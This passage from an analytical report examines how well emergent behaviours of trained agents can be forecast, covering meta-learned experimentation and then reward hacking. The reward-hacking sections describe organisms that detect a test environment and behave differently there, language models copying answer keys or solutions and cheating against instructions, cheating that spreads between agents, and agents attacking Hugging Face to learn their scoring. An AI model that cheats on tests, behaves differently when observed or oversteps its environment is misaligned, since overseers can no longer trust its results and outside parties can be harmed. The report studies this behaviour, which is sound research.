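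Ortega and colleagues illustrate the updating with a much simpler task, predicting tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the best estimate of the probability that the next toss is heads, after $n$ heads in $t$ tosses, is $(n+1)/(t+2)$. A predictor therefore needs to remember only the two totals, not the order of the tosses. They trained a small network on many such coins, without giving it this formula, and found that the structure of its memory closely resembled that of a predictor that stores only these totals.

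A year later, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the best policy exactly. Ten were prediction tasks. The other four were bandits with two actions of unknown payoff, each lasting 20 steps. The researchers trained ten networks on each task, and the networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents. Separate training runs differed early on but converged on the same behaviour.

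They also compared what the two kinds of agent store in memory. They could reconstruct the Bayes-optimal agent's running totals from the network's memory and act on them with almost no loss, but they could not always do the reverse and reconstruct the network's memory from those totals. They think the networks kept details that the task did not require, such as the order of heads and tails.

These bandits are close to the worked example, so they are good evidence that training can teach an agent when to give up immediate reward for information. But Mikulik and colleagues state that the result holds only if the network can represent the best policy and training finds it, and they warn that either condition may fail in more complex tasks. AdA was still improving after five weeks of training, so it had not met the second condition. We can therefore use the theory to predict the direction in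 which training pushes an agent, but not how far the agent will get.

Ortega and colleagues also ask what property training tasks must have to produce a capability that designers want. They pose this as an open problem, and it is nearly the reverse of this report's question. They knew of no adequate formal language for describing the structure of tasks. For experimentation, the worked example gives a partial answer. The tasks need hidden facts that affect reward, stay the same long enough to be useful, and are discoverable by the agent without too much loss.

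Designers can create these conditions without intending to. Ortega and colleagues show that a learner with limited memory can meta-learn from a single long stream of data, because its memory keeps returning to the same state and each return acts like the start of a new task. They add that it is hard to control what such a learner learns. A forecaster should therefore look for hidden facts that recur, whether or not the designers divided training into trials.

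### What AdA did with its trials

DeepMind tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks excluded from training, giving it between 1 and 13 trials. The researchers compared its reward in the last trial with that of a version fine-tuned on the test tasks. AdA's score improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. Learning to adapt did not lower its score on a single trial, where it did as well as an agent trained only on single trials.

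AdA's behaviour is easiest to follow in a handmade task called Wrong Pair Disappears. The agent has to hold a black cube, which does not exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. In its first trial or two, AdA tries different combinations and either finds the solution or reaches a dead end. In later trials it collects the right objects by a shorter route. With eight trials, it does nearly as well as the fine-tuned agent.

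The researchers gave this task and 29 other handmade ones to 100 people, who had first practised on 23 training tasks. People can't erase their memory of a task, so no one attempted the same task twice, and each attempt had a set number of trials. Median scores rose with more trials for both AdA and the people, and AdA's rose at least as steeply. This compares only how quickly they adapted to a new task, since AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps and the people had handled objects all their lives. Some people also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

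In a separate experiment, two agents with the same goal learned to share the work. In one task, a wall separated them and they passed objects over it. Pairs of trained agents did much better than a trained agent paired with one that acted at random. This is weak evidence of a division of labour, because a random partner may get in the way as well as fail to help. A partner that stood still would have made a better comparison.

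The experimentation was an aim as much as a forecast. Bauer and colleagues cite both theoretical papers and write that agents trained this way are known to be able to converge to Bayes-optimal behaviour, but they give no probability or deadline, and they had designed the tasks to require experimentation. They also mention Alchemy, an earlier environment that inspired their production rules. Its designers trained an agent with a small Transformer in much the same way, and it did only marginally better than a random heuristic. An outsider who knew about that result would have had reason to doubt that AdA would work.

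### The prediction that AdA did not confirm

The worked example predicts that the agent will experiment and, more specifically, that it will sometimes accept a lower score in the first trial when it expects more trials. Bauer and colleagues compared AdA's first-trial scores on the test tasks when it had one trial and when it had eight, and found them almost identical. AdA could see how many trials were left, but this information had almost no effect on its first-trial score.

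"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" offers two explanations. One is that the best policy for these tasks may be the same in both cases. In Wrong Pair Disappears, for example, the agent earns nothing until it makes the cube, so it has no safe option to give up and has to try combinations even if it has only one trial. The other is that training discouraged patience, because AdA learned from the rewards of every trial and discounted later rewards.

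Discounting can matter a great deal here. Let a point in the next trial be worth $\delta$ points now. With two trials, the gamble in the worked example beats the safe option when

$$0.5+\delta > 0.6(1+\delta),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \delta>0.25.$$

Suppose AdA had the same discount as the original XLand agents, 0.99 per step. A ten-second trial has 75 steps, so $\delta = 0.99^{75} \approx 0.47$ and the agent should gamble. A 40-second trial has 300 steps, so $\delta \approx 0.05$. The agent should then never gamble, because even with endless trials ahead, $\delta$ would have to be above 0.2. Someone who knew about the hidden rules and repeated trials but not the discount could have made the wrong forecast.

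Bauer and colleagues describe AdA's exploration as "hypothesis-driven". Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, define this as forming hypotheses and then choosing the actions most likely to tell them apart. AdA tries combinations and remembers the results, but the published scores do not show whether it chooses trials for the information they will provide or just tries combinations that might work until one does. The worked example would make a good probe task. If AdA took the safe option when it had one trial and gambled when it had two, it would be giving up the safe option to gain information for the second trial.

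### The learner and the tasks both matter

Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which compress everything they have seen into a running summary. DeepMind tried a plain recurrent network in place of AdA's Transformer, but it could not adapt in this environment. Adding an attention mechanism, which let the network look back at stored records of earlier moments, recovered most of the Transformer's performance. The theory applies equally to all these networks, so a forecaster relying on it alone would have expected the plain one to experiment too. This is a clear example of the difficulty that Mikulik and colleagues warned about.

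Performance also rose smoothly with the size of the Transformer and the length of its memory. Bauer and colleagues plotted these results on transformed axes, with $\log x$ for size or memory and $-\log(1-y)$ for the score $y$, and the points fell roughly on straight lines. A straight line on these axes means that

$$1-y = C\,x^{-a},$$

so the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one shrinks by the same proportion each time $x$ doubles. If one doubling took the score from 0.80 to 0.85, for example, the next would take it to about 0.89. The slopes were steeper when agents had more trials, so larger networks and longer memories helped most with adaptation.

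These curves look useful for forecasting, but they cover a limited range. The largest Transformer had 265 million parameters, about 44 times as many as the smallest, and the longest memory was only seven times the shortest. Every network also trained for the same number of steps, which required far more computation for the large ones. When total computation was held equal, performance peaked at about 57 million parameters and then declined. The largest network also depended on a smaller agent to imitate during its first four billion steps. Without that agent, it did much worse than a network less than a tenth of its size.

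Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher on unfamiliar tasks than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, especially on the tasks they found hardest. The larger network gained more from the extra tasks, perhaps because it was more prone to overfitting a small pool. Selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's ability also worked much better than sampling them at random.

The number of trials in training affected how long agents kept improving. Agents trained on at most six trials stopped improving after 13 trials. Agents trained on up to 24 trials, with memory extended to match, continued to adapt for more than 30 minutes. A longer memory made no difference without the extra trials. Someone who knew only the range of trials in training could have predicted roughly where improvement would stop, though the agents kept improving well beyond that range.

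### The Spacer Tool failure

In a handmade task called Spacer Tool, the agent has to bring two objects close together, but lifting them or touching them with its body destroys them. The solution is to push them with a third object. People could solve this task, but AdA could not. Bauer and colleagues explain that situations that require using one object as a tool to move another are extremely rare in XLand.

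If that is the reason, someone could have forecast the failure by examining the training tasks. If trial lengths and numbers were evenly spread, AdA's 100 billion steps amount to about 150 million episodes, each a series of trials at one task. Suppose one episode in ten million required a spacer, and an agent without the skill found the solution by accident in one such episode out of 100. AdA would have met about 15 of these episodes and had only a 14% chance of being rewarded even once for using a spacer. Both frequencies are invented, but they show how a skill can be practically absent from a very large amount of training.

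The curriculum may have made the problem worse. An agent that always fails at a task soon learns to expect no reward. Its prediction is then accurate, so the task doesn't qualify for the archive. A rule that selects tasks at the edge of an agent's ability will tend to exclude those well beyond it.

Rarity doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The researchers also fine-tuned an agent on the handmade tasks, including Spacer Tool, and it still failed at Spacer Tool. Having a person demonstrate the solution to AdA in the first trial didn't help either, although demonstrations did work in some other tasks, including one in which AdA had to find a hidden yellow cube. The fine-tuned agent's failure suggests that the first success was very hard to reach, because an agent that pushes an object slightly the wrong way gets no reward for coming close. The failure also counts against the view, mentioned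 with XLand's improvised ramp, that agents would easily learn to build ramps if some training worlds required it. Such worlds might not be enough unless some of them were easy.

A forecaster should therefore estimate how often training will reward a competence, which depends on how often it is needed and how often a novice would find it by chance. If training will almost never reward the competence, it will probably be absent. This forecast is much narrower than the belief that hide-and-seek had no strategies left.

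Explaining one failure after the fact is weak evidence for such a method. Training also rarely required agents to push objects instead of carrying them, or to avoid looking at things, and the handmade tasks include both. A fair way to check the method would be to rank all 30 handmade tasks by how often training rewarded the skills they need, and only then compare the ranking with AdA's scores.

### Exploration that comes from the learning method

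AdA learned to explore because training rewarded exploration. Exploration can also come from the way an agent learns, even when it receives no reward. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied SGCRL, a method that gives an agent a single goal and no reward for progress, in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. Agents trained this way search their surroundings effectively, and earlier work had not explained why.

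SGCRL represents each state $s$ of the world by a list of numbers $\psi(s)$. Training makes the representation of an action similar to those of the states that tend to follow it, and different from those of unrelated states. The agent then prefers actions whose representations resemble that of its goal, $g$. Bastankhah and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this is equivalent to collecting a hidden reward of

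$$\psi(s)^{\top}\psi(g)$$

in each state, which is high when the state resembles the goal in the agent's own representation.

At the start, nearly all states look alike to the agent, so they all resemble the goal. As the agent visits places without finding the goal, it learns to tell them apart. The features those places share don't help with this, so training removes them, including the resemblance to the goal. The agent then favors places it hasn't visited. Once it reaches the goal, the states along the successful path come to resemble the goal more closely, and the agent follows that path again.

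The researchers tested this account by changing the agent's representations of places. When they gave one patch of a maze the same representation as the goal, the agent often made a detour there, even on successful runs. When they gave a room the opposite representation, the agent avoided it and found another way. They also built a version that stored the numbers for each state in a table instead of using a neural network, and it still explored well on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A version that stored only a single similarity score for each pair of states needed about 100 times as much experience.

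A forecaster who knew only SGCRL's environment and its lack of rewards might have expected aimless wandering. They would need to know the algorithm to make a better forecast. Bastankhah and colleagues similarly conclude that nobody can reliably predict when exploration will emerge without understanding what drives it. Their evidence covers one family of algorithms and goal-reaching tasks, and they cannot yet guarantee how much experience the method needs.

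### Later agents and generated worlds

The Bayes-optimal account also predicts when agents will *not* learn to experiment. A later project, *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), illustrates this. It trained agents on tens of millions of generated two-dimensional physics puzzles. The agent controls motors and thrusters and must make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The same rules can describe a walking robot, a catapult or a game of pinball.

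Without any practice, the trained agents solved most of the small handmade test puzzles and some of the medium-sized ones. On large puzzles they improved slowly and unevenly. Fine-tuning an agent on a particular puzzle took much less experience than training one from scratch, and fine-tuned agents solved some puzzles that agents trained from scratch could not.

In Kinetix, the agent can observe everything relevant, including each shape's position, speed, mass and friction. It therefore has no hidden facts to discover by experimenting, and Matthews and colleagues note that it needs no memory. One could have forecast from this alone that Kinetix would produce skilled control but not AdA's kind of experimentation. Hiding the friction, allowing repeated attempts and adding a memory would test this account. If it is right, agents should start by pushing an object to see how far it slides, provided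 the knowledge is worth the time it takes to get.

Kinetix also selects its puzzles in a way that could leave gaps in an agent's skills. If the agent solves a puzzle with probability $p$, the selection rule gives that puzzle a score of $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it never succeeds. This usefully removes impossible puzzles, but it also removes possible ones that the agent has never solved. Forecasters can look for missing skills among the puzzles that such a rule discards.

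This reasoning is harder to apply to agents that start from models already trained on human material. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent built on the company's Gemini models. It plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Most of its training data came from recordings of people playing. It can then keep learning in unfamiliar worlds, including photorealistic ones that another model, Genie 3, generates from text or an image. One model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another scores the attempts.

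These worlds may contain many hidden facts, but they are no longer the only source of the agent's abilities. Even if no task in the generated worlds required a spacer, a forecast that the agent would never use one could easily be wrong, because people write about poking things with sticks and do it in games. The forecaster would also have to know what the model learned from human material, which is much harder to list than the rules of XLand.

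Researchers could separate the two influences by testing the agent on tasks with hidden rules and repeated attempts, both before and after it learns from its own experience. If it already experimented well beforehand, the ability came from Gemini or from the recordings of people. If it improved only after practising in worlds where experimenting helped, the explanation for AdA would apply to it too. The tests would have to be short, or give the agent a written record to consult, because *SIMA 2* acts on recent frames and the text of earlier exchanges, and it can't use the result of an experiment it has forgotten.

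## Exploiting flaws in simulators and scoring rules

Many researchers expect trained agents to exploit flaws, but the particular exploits, such as box surfing, keep surprising them. Exploits are therefore a good test of whether people can forecast a kind of capability without foreseeing its instances, and whether such forecasts are worth making.

### Falling creatures and an empty list

Many of the best-known exploits come from digital evolution, in which a program copies candidate designs with random changes and lets the more successful ones produce more copies. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers in the field for stories of results that had surprised them, and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

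In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. Each creature's score was its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped they would evolve legs or snake-like movement, but they grew tall and rigid and fell over, some with a somersault. Falling could score well without any control of the joints. When a rigid ten-metre pole topples about its foot, its centre moves five metres sideways, which averages half a metre per second over the ten seconds. To prevent creatures from scoring this way, Sims had to let them settle before measuring their speed.

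GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs, evolves patches and scores each one by how many tests the repaired program passes. In one evaluation, the tests for a program that sorts numbers checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to bring aircraft to a smooth stop on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing.

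In an experiment with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, Charles Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms still sped up, because they had evolved to recognize the test environment, whose inputs never changed, and to stop copying themselves there.

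Lehman and colleagues separate flaws in the measure of success from bugs in the software or hardware, a difference that matters to a forecaster. Anyone who read Sims's scoring rule could have looked for the easiest way to cover ground in ten seconds, and might have thought of falling. Foreseeing Feldt's result would have required asking what the simulator did with numbers too large to store. Both results are easier to see afterwards, and Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known result was.

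Hide-and-seek had flaws in both its simulator and its scoring rule. Besides surfing, Baker and colleagues mention hiders that ran out of the arena while shielding themselves with boxes, and agents that exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics. Hiders ran away because the scoring rule gave them no reason to stay until the researchers penalized leaving. Baker and colleagues cite Lehman and colleagues' collection, which had appeared more than a year before the hide-and-seek results. The collection provided a general warning about such flaws, but nothing in it suggested surfing.

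Only Ofria's organisms and the hide-and-seek agents came from open-ended processes. Sims, Feldt and the users of GenProg searched for high scores on fixed tasks, so exploits can arise without open-ended training.

### Why some exploit is likely when each one is not

Designers can block only the unintended ways to score well that they think of. A search tries far more behaviours than they could imagine, and it doesn't distinguish a clever solution from a cheat if both score well. If enough exploitable flaws remain, the search will probably find one.

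Suppose an environment has 200 flaws, and training has a 1% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance that it finds at least one is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

Suppose a training environment has 200 flaws, and training has an independent 1% chance of finding and exploiting each one. There is about an 87% chance that training exploits at least one flaw, but only an 18% chance that it exploits any of the 20 a forecaster might list in advance. Repairing those 20 would barely help, because the remaining 180 still give an 84% chance of an exploit. The designers would have to repair 190 flaws to bring the chance below 10%.

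Fixing a flaw can also create a new one. After Sims's work, Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole. They toppled over and swung their foot into the air, which improved their score nearly tenfold without jumping.

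The 87% depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the chance of finding each flaw were 0.1%, the chance of at least one exploit would be only 18%, and at 2% it would be 98%. It also depends on independence, which often fails because the same conditions affect many flaws at once. Suppose half of all learners are too weak to find any flaw, and the other half find each with probability 0.02. The average is still 1% per flaw, but the chance of at least one exploit falls to

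$$0.5\times\left(1-0.98^{200}\right)\approx 0.49.$$

If every flaw depended on the same discovery, so that a learner found either all 200 or none, the chance would be 1%. Real environments lie between these cases. For example, many flaws may come from one shortcut in the physics engine, and discovering one flaw may lead to several others.

Finding one exploit can also make an agent less likely to find others, because it may settle on the first and stop looking. It will then display fewer exploits, but this doesn't reduce its chance of finding the first.

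### Is "there will be exploits" worth saying?

One objection is that this forecast is too safe. Nobody who has read a few such stories would give exploits a low probability, so a forecaster gains almost nothing by predicting them. The forecast also doesn't tell designers which flaws to repair.

More stories will not answer this objection. In 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described several well-known cases, including a boat that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race. Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, later wrote a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection. They present 26 accounts, 16 of them newly documented, and invite readers to submit more. They separate cases in which an AI system satisfies the letter of its objective from cases in which it breaks the intended limits of its environment. These lists show that exploits occur in many fields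 and with many methods, but they can't show how often, because nobody submits accounts of training runs in which nothing odd happened.

A more useful forecast would cover how often exploits will occur, under what conditions, and of what type. Measurements of language models suggest that the rate can vary widely between sets of tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, tested an early version of OpenAI's model o3 on two such sets and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). ("Reward hacking" is the usual term for exploiting flaws in how work is scored.) The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on the AI research tasks of RE-Bench, including every run on one of those tasks.

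Suppose half of all runs come from each set. A forecaster who knew both rates would lose about 0.15 bits less per run, on average, than an outsider who knew only the overall rate of 15%. Over 100 runs the difference adds up to about 15 bits, so the forecaster would typically have given the results tens of thousands of times the outsider's probability, a gap that luck could hardly explain. A forecast of conditions can therefore be very informative even when the forecast of the class is not.

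METR suggests that the cheating rates differed because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made cheating easier and may have led the model to consider it. METR offers this explanation after the fact, and notes that RE-Bench may also be harder and that the software around the model differed. It also looked for cheating in different ways, inspecting unusually high scores on RE-Bench and having another model read the HCAST runs. A proper test would use the same tasks and vary only whether the model can see the scoring function.

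The type of exploit may be easier to forecast. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents trained on a mixture of tasks, including several kinds of programming. Their exploits mostly consisted of finding a finished solution in the environment and reusing it. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) reports that the software company Cursor found the same type on a larger scale. Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark, and the model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. Copying an answer is much less work than deriving one, so a forecaster could expect copying wherever an answer is accessible.

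### Predicting the takeover before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before a training run begins, when reward hacking will take over. They define its onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. The models train on programming problems in two environments, each with a known loophole. One lets the model influence how its program is checked, and the other rewards programs that work only on the examples shown.

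The simulator does not represent the model's network. For each problem it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack, or something else. At each simulated step it draws a batch of attempts $B_t$ from these probabilities $S_t$ and updates them roughly as follows:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t).$$

The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do on each problem ($\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry). The term $\beta$ adds new tendencies, including those that spread from one problem to another. Deng and colleagues estimate both from a few real training runs, then simulate a new training recipe many times to get a range of onset dates.

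They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict eight unseen recipes for a model with 4 billion. Its typical error in the median onset was 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each target recipe had an error of 23.5%, because onset varies a lot between runs of the same recipe. The simulator also ranked the recipes well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual order.

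The model's initial rate of hacking was a poor guide to when the onset would come, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. Hacking took over sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem. This makes sense if hacks are rare at first, because training can reinforce a hack only after the model has produced it. If one attempt in 200 is a hack, 16 attempts have an 8% chance of including at least one, and 64 attempts have a 27% chance. Starting with easy problems also tended to make the onset earlier, perhaps because the hard problems were then grouped together, where few honest solutions competed with the hacks.

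Deng and colleagues then tested the simulator's forecasts in real training. They used the simulator alone to choose four promising orders for the problems before training any models on them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. This is better evidence that the simulator can predict hacking than a good fit to finished runs, although the researchers had also designed the candidate orders to delay hacking.

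The method forecasts when models will exploit a known flaw, but it does not predict which flaws they will find. Deng and colleagues knew both loopholes in advance and had programs to detect their use. The simulator also needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems. If only the larger model were capable of an exploit, the smaller model's runs would contain no examples of it.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability, for instance by changing network size or training length. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but did worse on the measure the designers cared about. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly in kind once capability passed a threshold, and a forecaster extending the trend from weaker agents would have missed the change.

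### Rates in current language models

Models now cheat often enough on difficult tasks to distort the results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that agents cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat in about 80% of its runs on an early version of MirrorCode, a programming test. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes the 80% figure as the rate once the task was hard enough.

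The 16% figure includes only apparent successes, while the 80% figure also includes failed attempts to cheat. We therefore can't infer a trend from these figures and o3's 0.7%.

Frequent cheating also makes other capabilities harder to measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that in METR's June 2026 tests, the model cheated more than any other public model METR had evaluated. METR also estimated how long a task the model could handle, measured by the time a person would need. The estimates ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of them reliable.

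According to Rogero, Anthropic documented 18 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, two of them successful, to recover the answer key to BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, instead of searching for the answers.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero compares three analyses. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of tasks that nobody can complete honestly, more capable models also generally cheated more, except among Claude models. On SpecBench, which covers long programming tasks, more capable models generally cheated less. More capable models also seem to cheat in more sophisticated ways.

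Task difficulty and training seem to be better predictors of cheating. Models that don't cheat on the standard tasks in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) may start to cheat on harder versions. Thaman also compared two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, cheated substantially more. This would be expected if training rewards whatever scores well, but a comparison of only two models can't rule out other differences between them as the cause.

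Misunderstanding what users want does not fully explain why models cheat. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. In 20 attempts at another task, o3 planned to cheat 80% of the time, and the rate was the same when it was asked not to cheat. Forecasters would have been wrong about o3 if they had assumed that capable models would behave well once they understood what people wanted.

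METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation jointly attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Better measurement would make forecasts of these rates easier to check. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes adding known flaws to existing tasks, so that a program can record with certainty whether an agent uses them. Researchers can then also count the runs in which the agent doesn't use a flaw, which collections of anecdotes leave out. This method measures how readily agents use planted flaws, but it is weaker evidence of how often they find flaws nobody knew about.

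### Cheating that spreads between agents

Forecasting from such rates becomes harder when agents can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem from ImpossibleBench in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail that test, or stop and report the faulty test. Passing the test required cheating, which the instructions forbade.

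Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system would accept work that passed the visible tests. After a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

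Suppose a team has 16 agents, each with a 7% chance of cheating. If they act independently, there is a 69% chance that at least one will cheat, but the expected number of cheaters is only about one, and it is extremely unlikely that a majority will cheat. If the others then see a cheat accepted and 94% of them copy it, almost the whole team will cheat. Even perfect measurements of single agents would therefore give a badly wrong forecast for the group.

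Cheating also spread when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat. The reviewer approved just 1 of 172, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, but that any visible cheat also shows agents a method. If permission were all that mattered, rejecting cheats should stop them from spreading, but if agents mainly lack a method, someone would have to remove the cheat from the record. Vaid has not yet tested removal.

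Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. This negative result is useful because in a separate experiment, 70% of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation.

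Behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so a ranking of models from one setting may not hold in another.

Vaid committed to a design, an analysis and a range for each predicted result before every experiment, so these are unusually strict recorded forecasts. They predict rates and conditions, because the faulty test had already determined the flaw. They also cover only one type of task, into which the experimenter built a temptation, so the percentages should not be generalized to ordinary work.

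### Open-ended training and open settings

None of this evidence from language models shows what open-ended training does. Vaid's agents had fixed weights and learned nothing lasting from one another. METR tested models that could act in many ways on a computer, but the evaluations did not train them, and their developers disclose too little about their earlier training to show how open-ended it was. Deng and colleagues trained their models, but on a fixed pool of fewer than 1,000 problems in each environment.

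There is reason to expect open-ended training to produce more exploits. A designer with one fixed task can watch for exploits and fix the flaws behind them until few are left, but new environments may bring new flaws. Suppose they bring 50 a month, each with a 1% chance of being discovered. Even if the designer had fixed every flaw in the original task, training would have a 39% chance of finding at least one of the added flaws within a month, and a 95% chance within six. These chances would be lower if every environment ran on the same physics engine, because many of the added flaws would be repeats of old ones.

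Competition can also make an old flaw worth exploiting, as it did when hiders locked the ramps and gave seekers a reason to surf on boxes. A long period without exploits is therefore weaker evidence of safety in self-play than on a fixed task.

The rule that selects tasks could also reinforce exploits. AdA's archive favoured tasks on which the agent predicted its own reward badly. If an agent stumbled on an exploit, its reward would far exceed its prediction, so the task could enter the archive and be repeated until the agent used the exploit routinely. Nobody has reported this happening in AdA. Researchers could check for it by inspecting the tasks with the largest unexpected gains, which might also reveal an exploit before the agents had mastered it.

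## Rerunning evolution to see which outcomes repeat

A single training run that produces box surfing or an improvised ramp can't show whether the set-up made that outcome likely or the agents got there by luck. Biologists have the same difficulty with life on Earth, which has only one history. In the laboratory, they can restart evolution many times and count how often each outcome recurs. Much open-ended training is modeled on evolution, so these counts give forecasters some idea of what to expect from it.

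### Gould's tape

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and replaying it like a tape. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again, even in a million replays. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) points out that Gould described two different experiments. One restarts the tape from exactly the same state, so any difference in the outcome must come from later accidents. The other changes a small detail at the start to see whether the outcome depends on it. Biologists use the word "contingency" for both. In machine learning, the first experiment would mean rerunning the same code with a new random seed, and the second would mean changing something about the agent or its early training.

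Gould's opponents point to convergence, the independent evolution of similar features. Carnivorous pitcher plants evolved in several unrelated groups, all on waterlogged, nutrient-poor soils. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the carnivores and again in two other groups of mammals. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris concludes that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". A forecast that agents will use tools wherever movable objects help them earn reward relies on much the same argument.

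Blount and colleagues object that biologists notice a convergence after it has happened, and rarely know how many other lineages faced the same conditions without evolving the feature. Biologists can just as easily list designs that evolved only once, such as elephants, octopuses and chameleons. Collections of AI exploits have the same weakness. Laboratory experiments can count the populations that don't evolve a feature as well as those that do.

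### Twelve flasks

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone, so they began genetically identical except for a harmless marker. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can revive later. The bacteria reproduce asexually and the populations never mix, so any differences between them must have arisen during the experiment.

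*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) and the 2018 review report how many populations underwent each change. Fitness here means success in direct competition with the ancestor.

| Change | Populations out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Higher fitness | 12 |
| Faster growth on glucose, and larger cells | 12 |
| Loss of the ability to live on ribose, another sugar | 12 |
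| More tightly coiled DNA | 10 |
| Much higher mutation rate | 6 |
| Growth on citrate in the presence of oxygen | 1 |

Predicting that fitness would rise was as safe as predicting that an agent's score will rise in training. Citrate is a much harder test of forecasting. The medium contains about 12 molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose, because the laboratory inherited a recipe devised for another purpose in 1950. *E. coli* can digest citrate but can't bring it into the cell when oxygen is present. It was clear from the recipe that a bacterium that overcame this obstacle would have a large food supply to itself. Blount writes that the researchers considered this possible, but he mentions no probability or date.

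The same reasoning would have correctly forecast forts and ramps in hide-and-seek, but here it would have been wrong for 11 of the 12 populations. A forecaster who gave each population a 90% chance of evolving to use citrate would have had an average log loss of about 3.1 bits, compared with 0.41 for one who gave each a 1-in-12 chance. It took over 30,000 generations for any population to evolve this ability, although each went through billions of mutations, enough for every simple mutation to occur many times.

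In January 2003 one flask turned unusually cloudy. Contamination had caused every earlier case of cloudiness, so the researchers threw the culture away and restarted the population from its last frozen sample. Within three weeks it was cloudy again. This time they tested the bacteria and found descendants of the original strain growing on citrate. Older samples showed that a few such cells had been present by generation 31,500.

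### Replaying one flask

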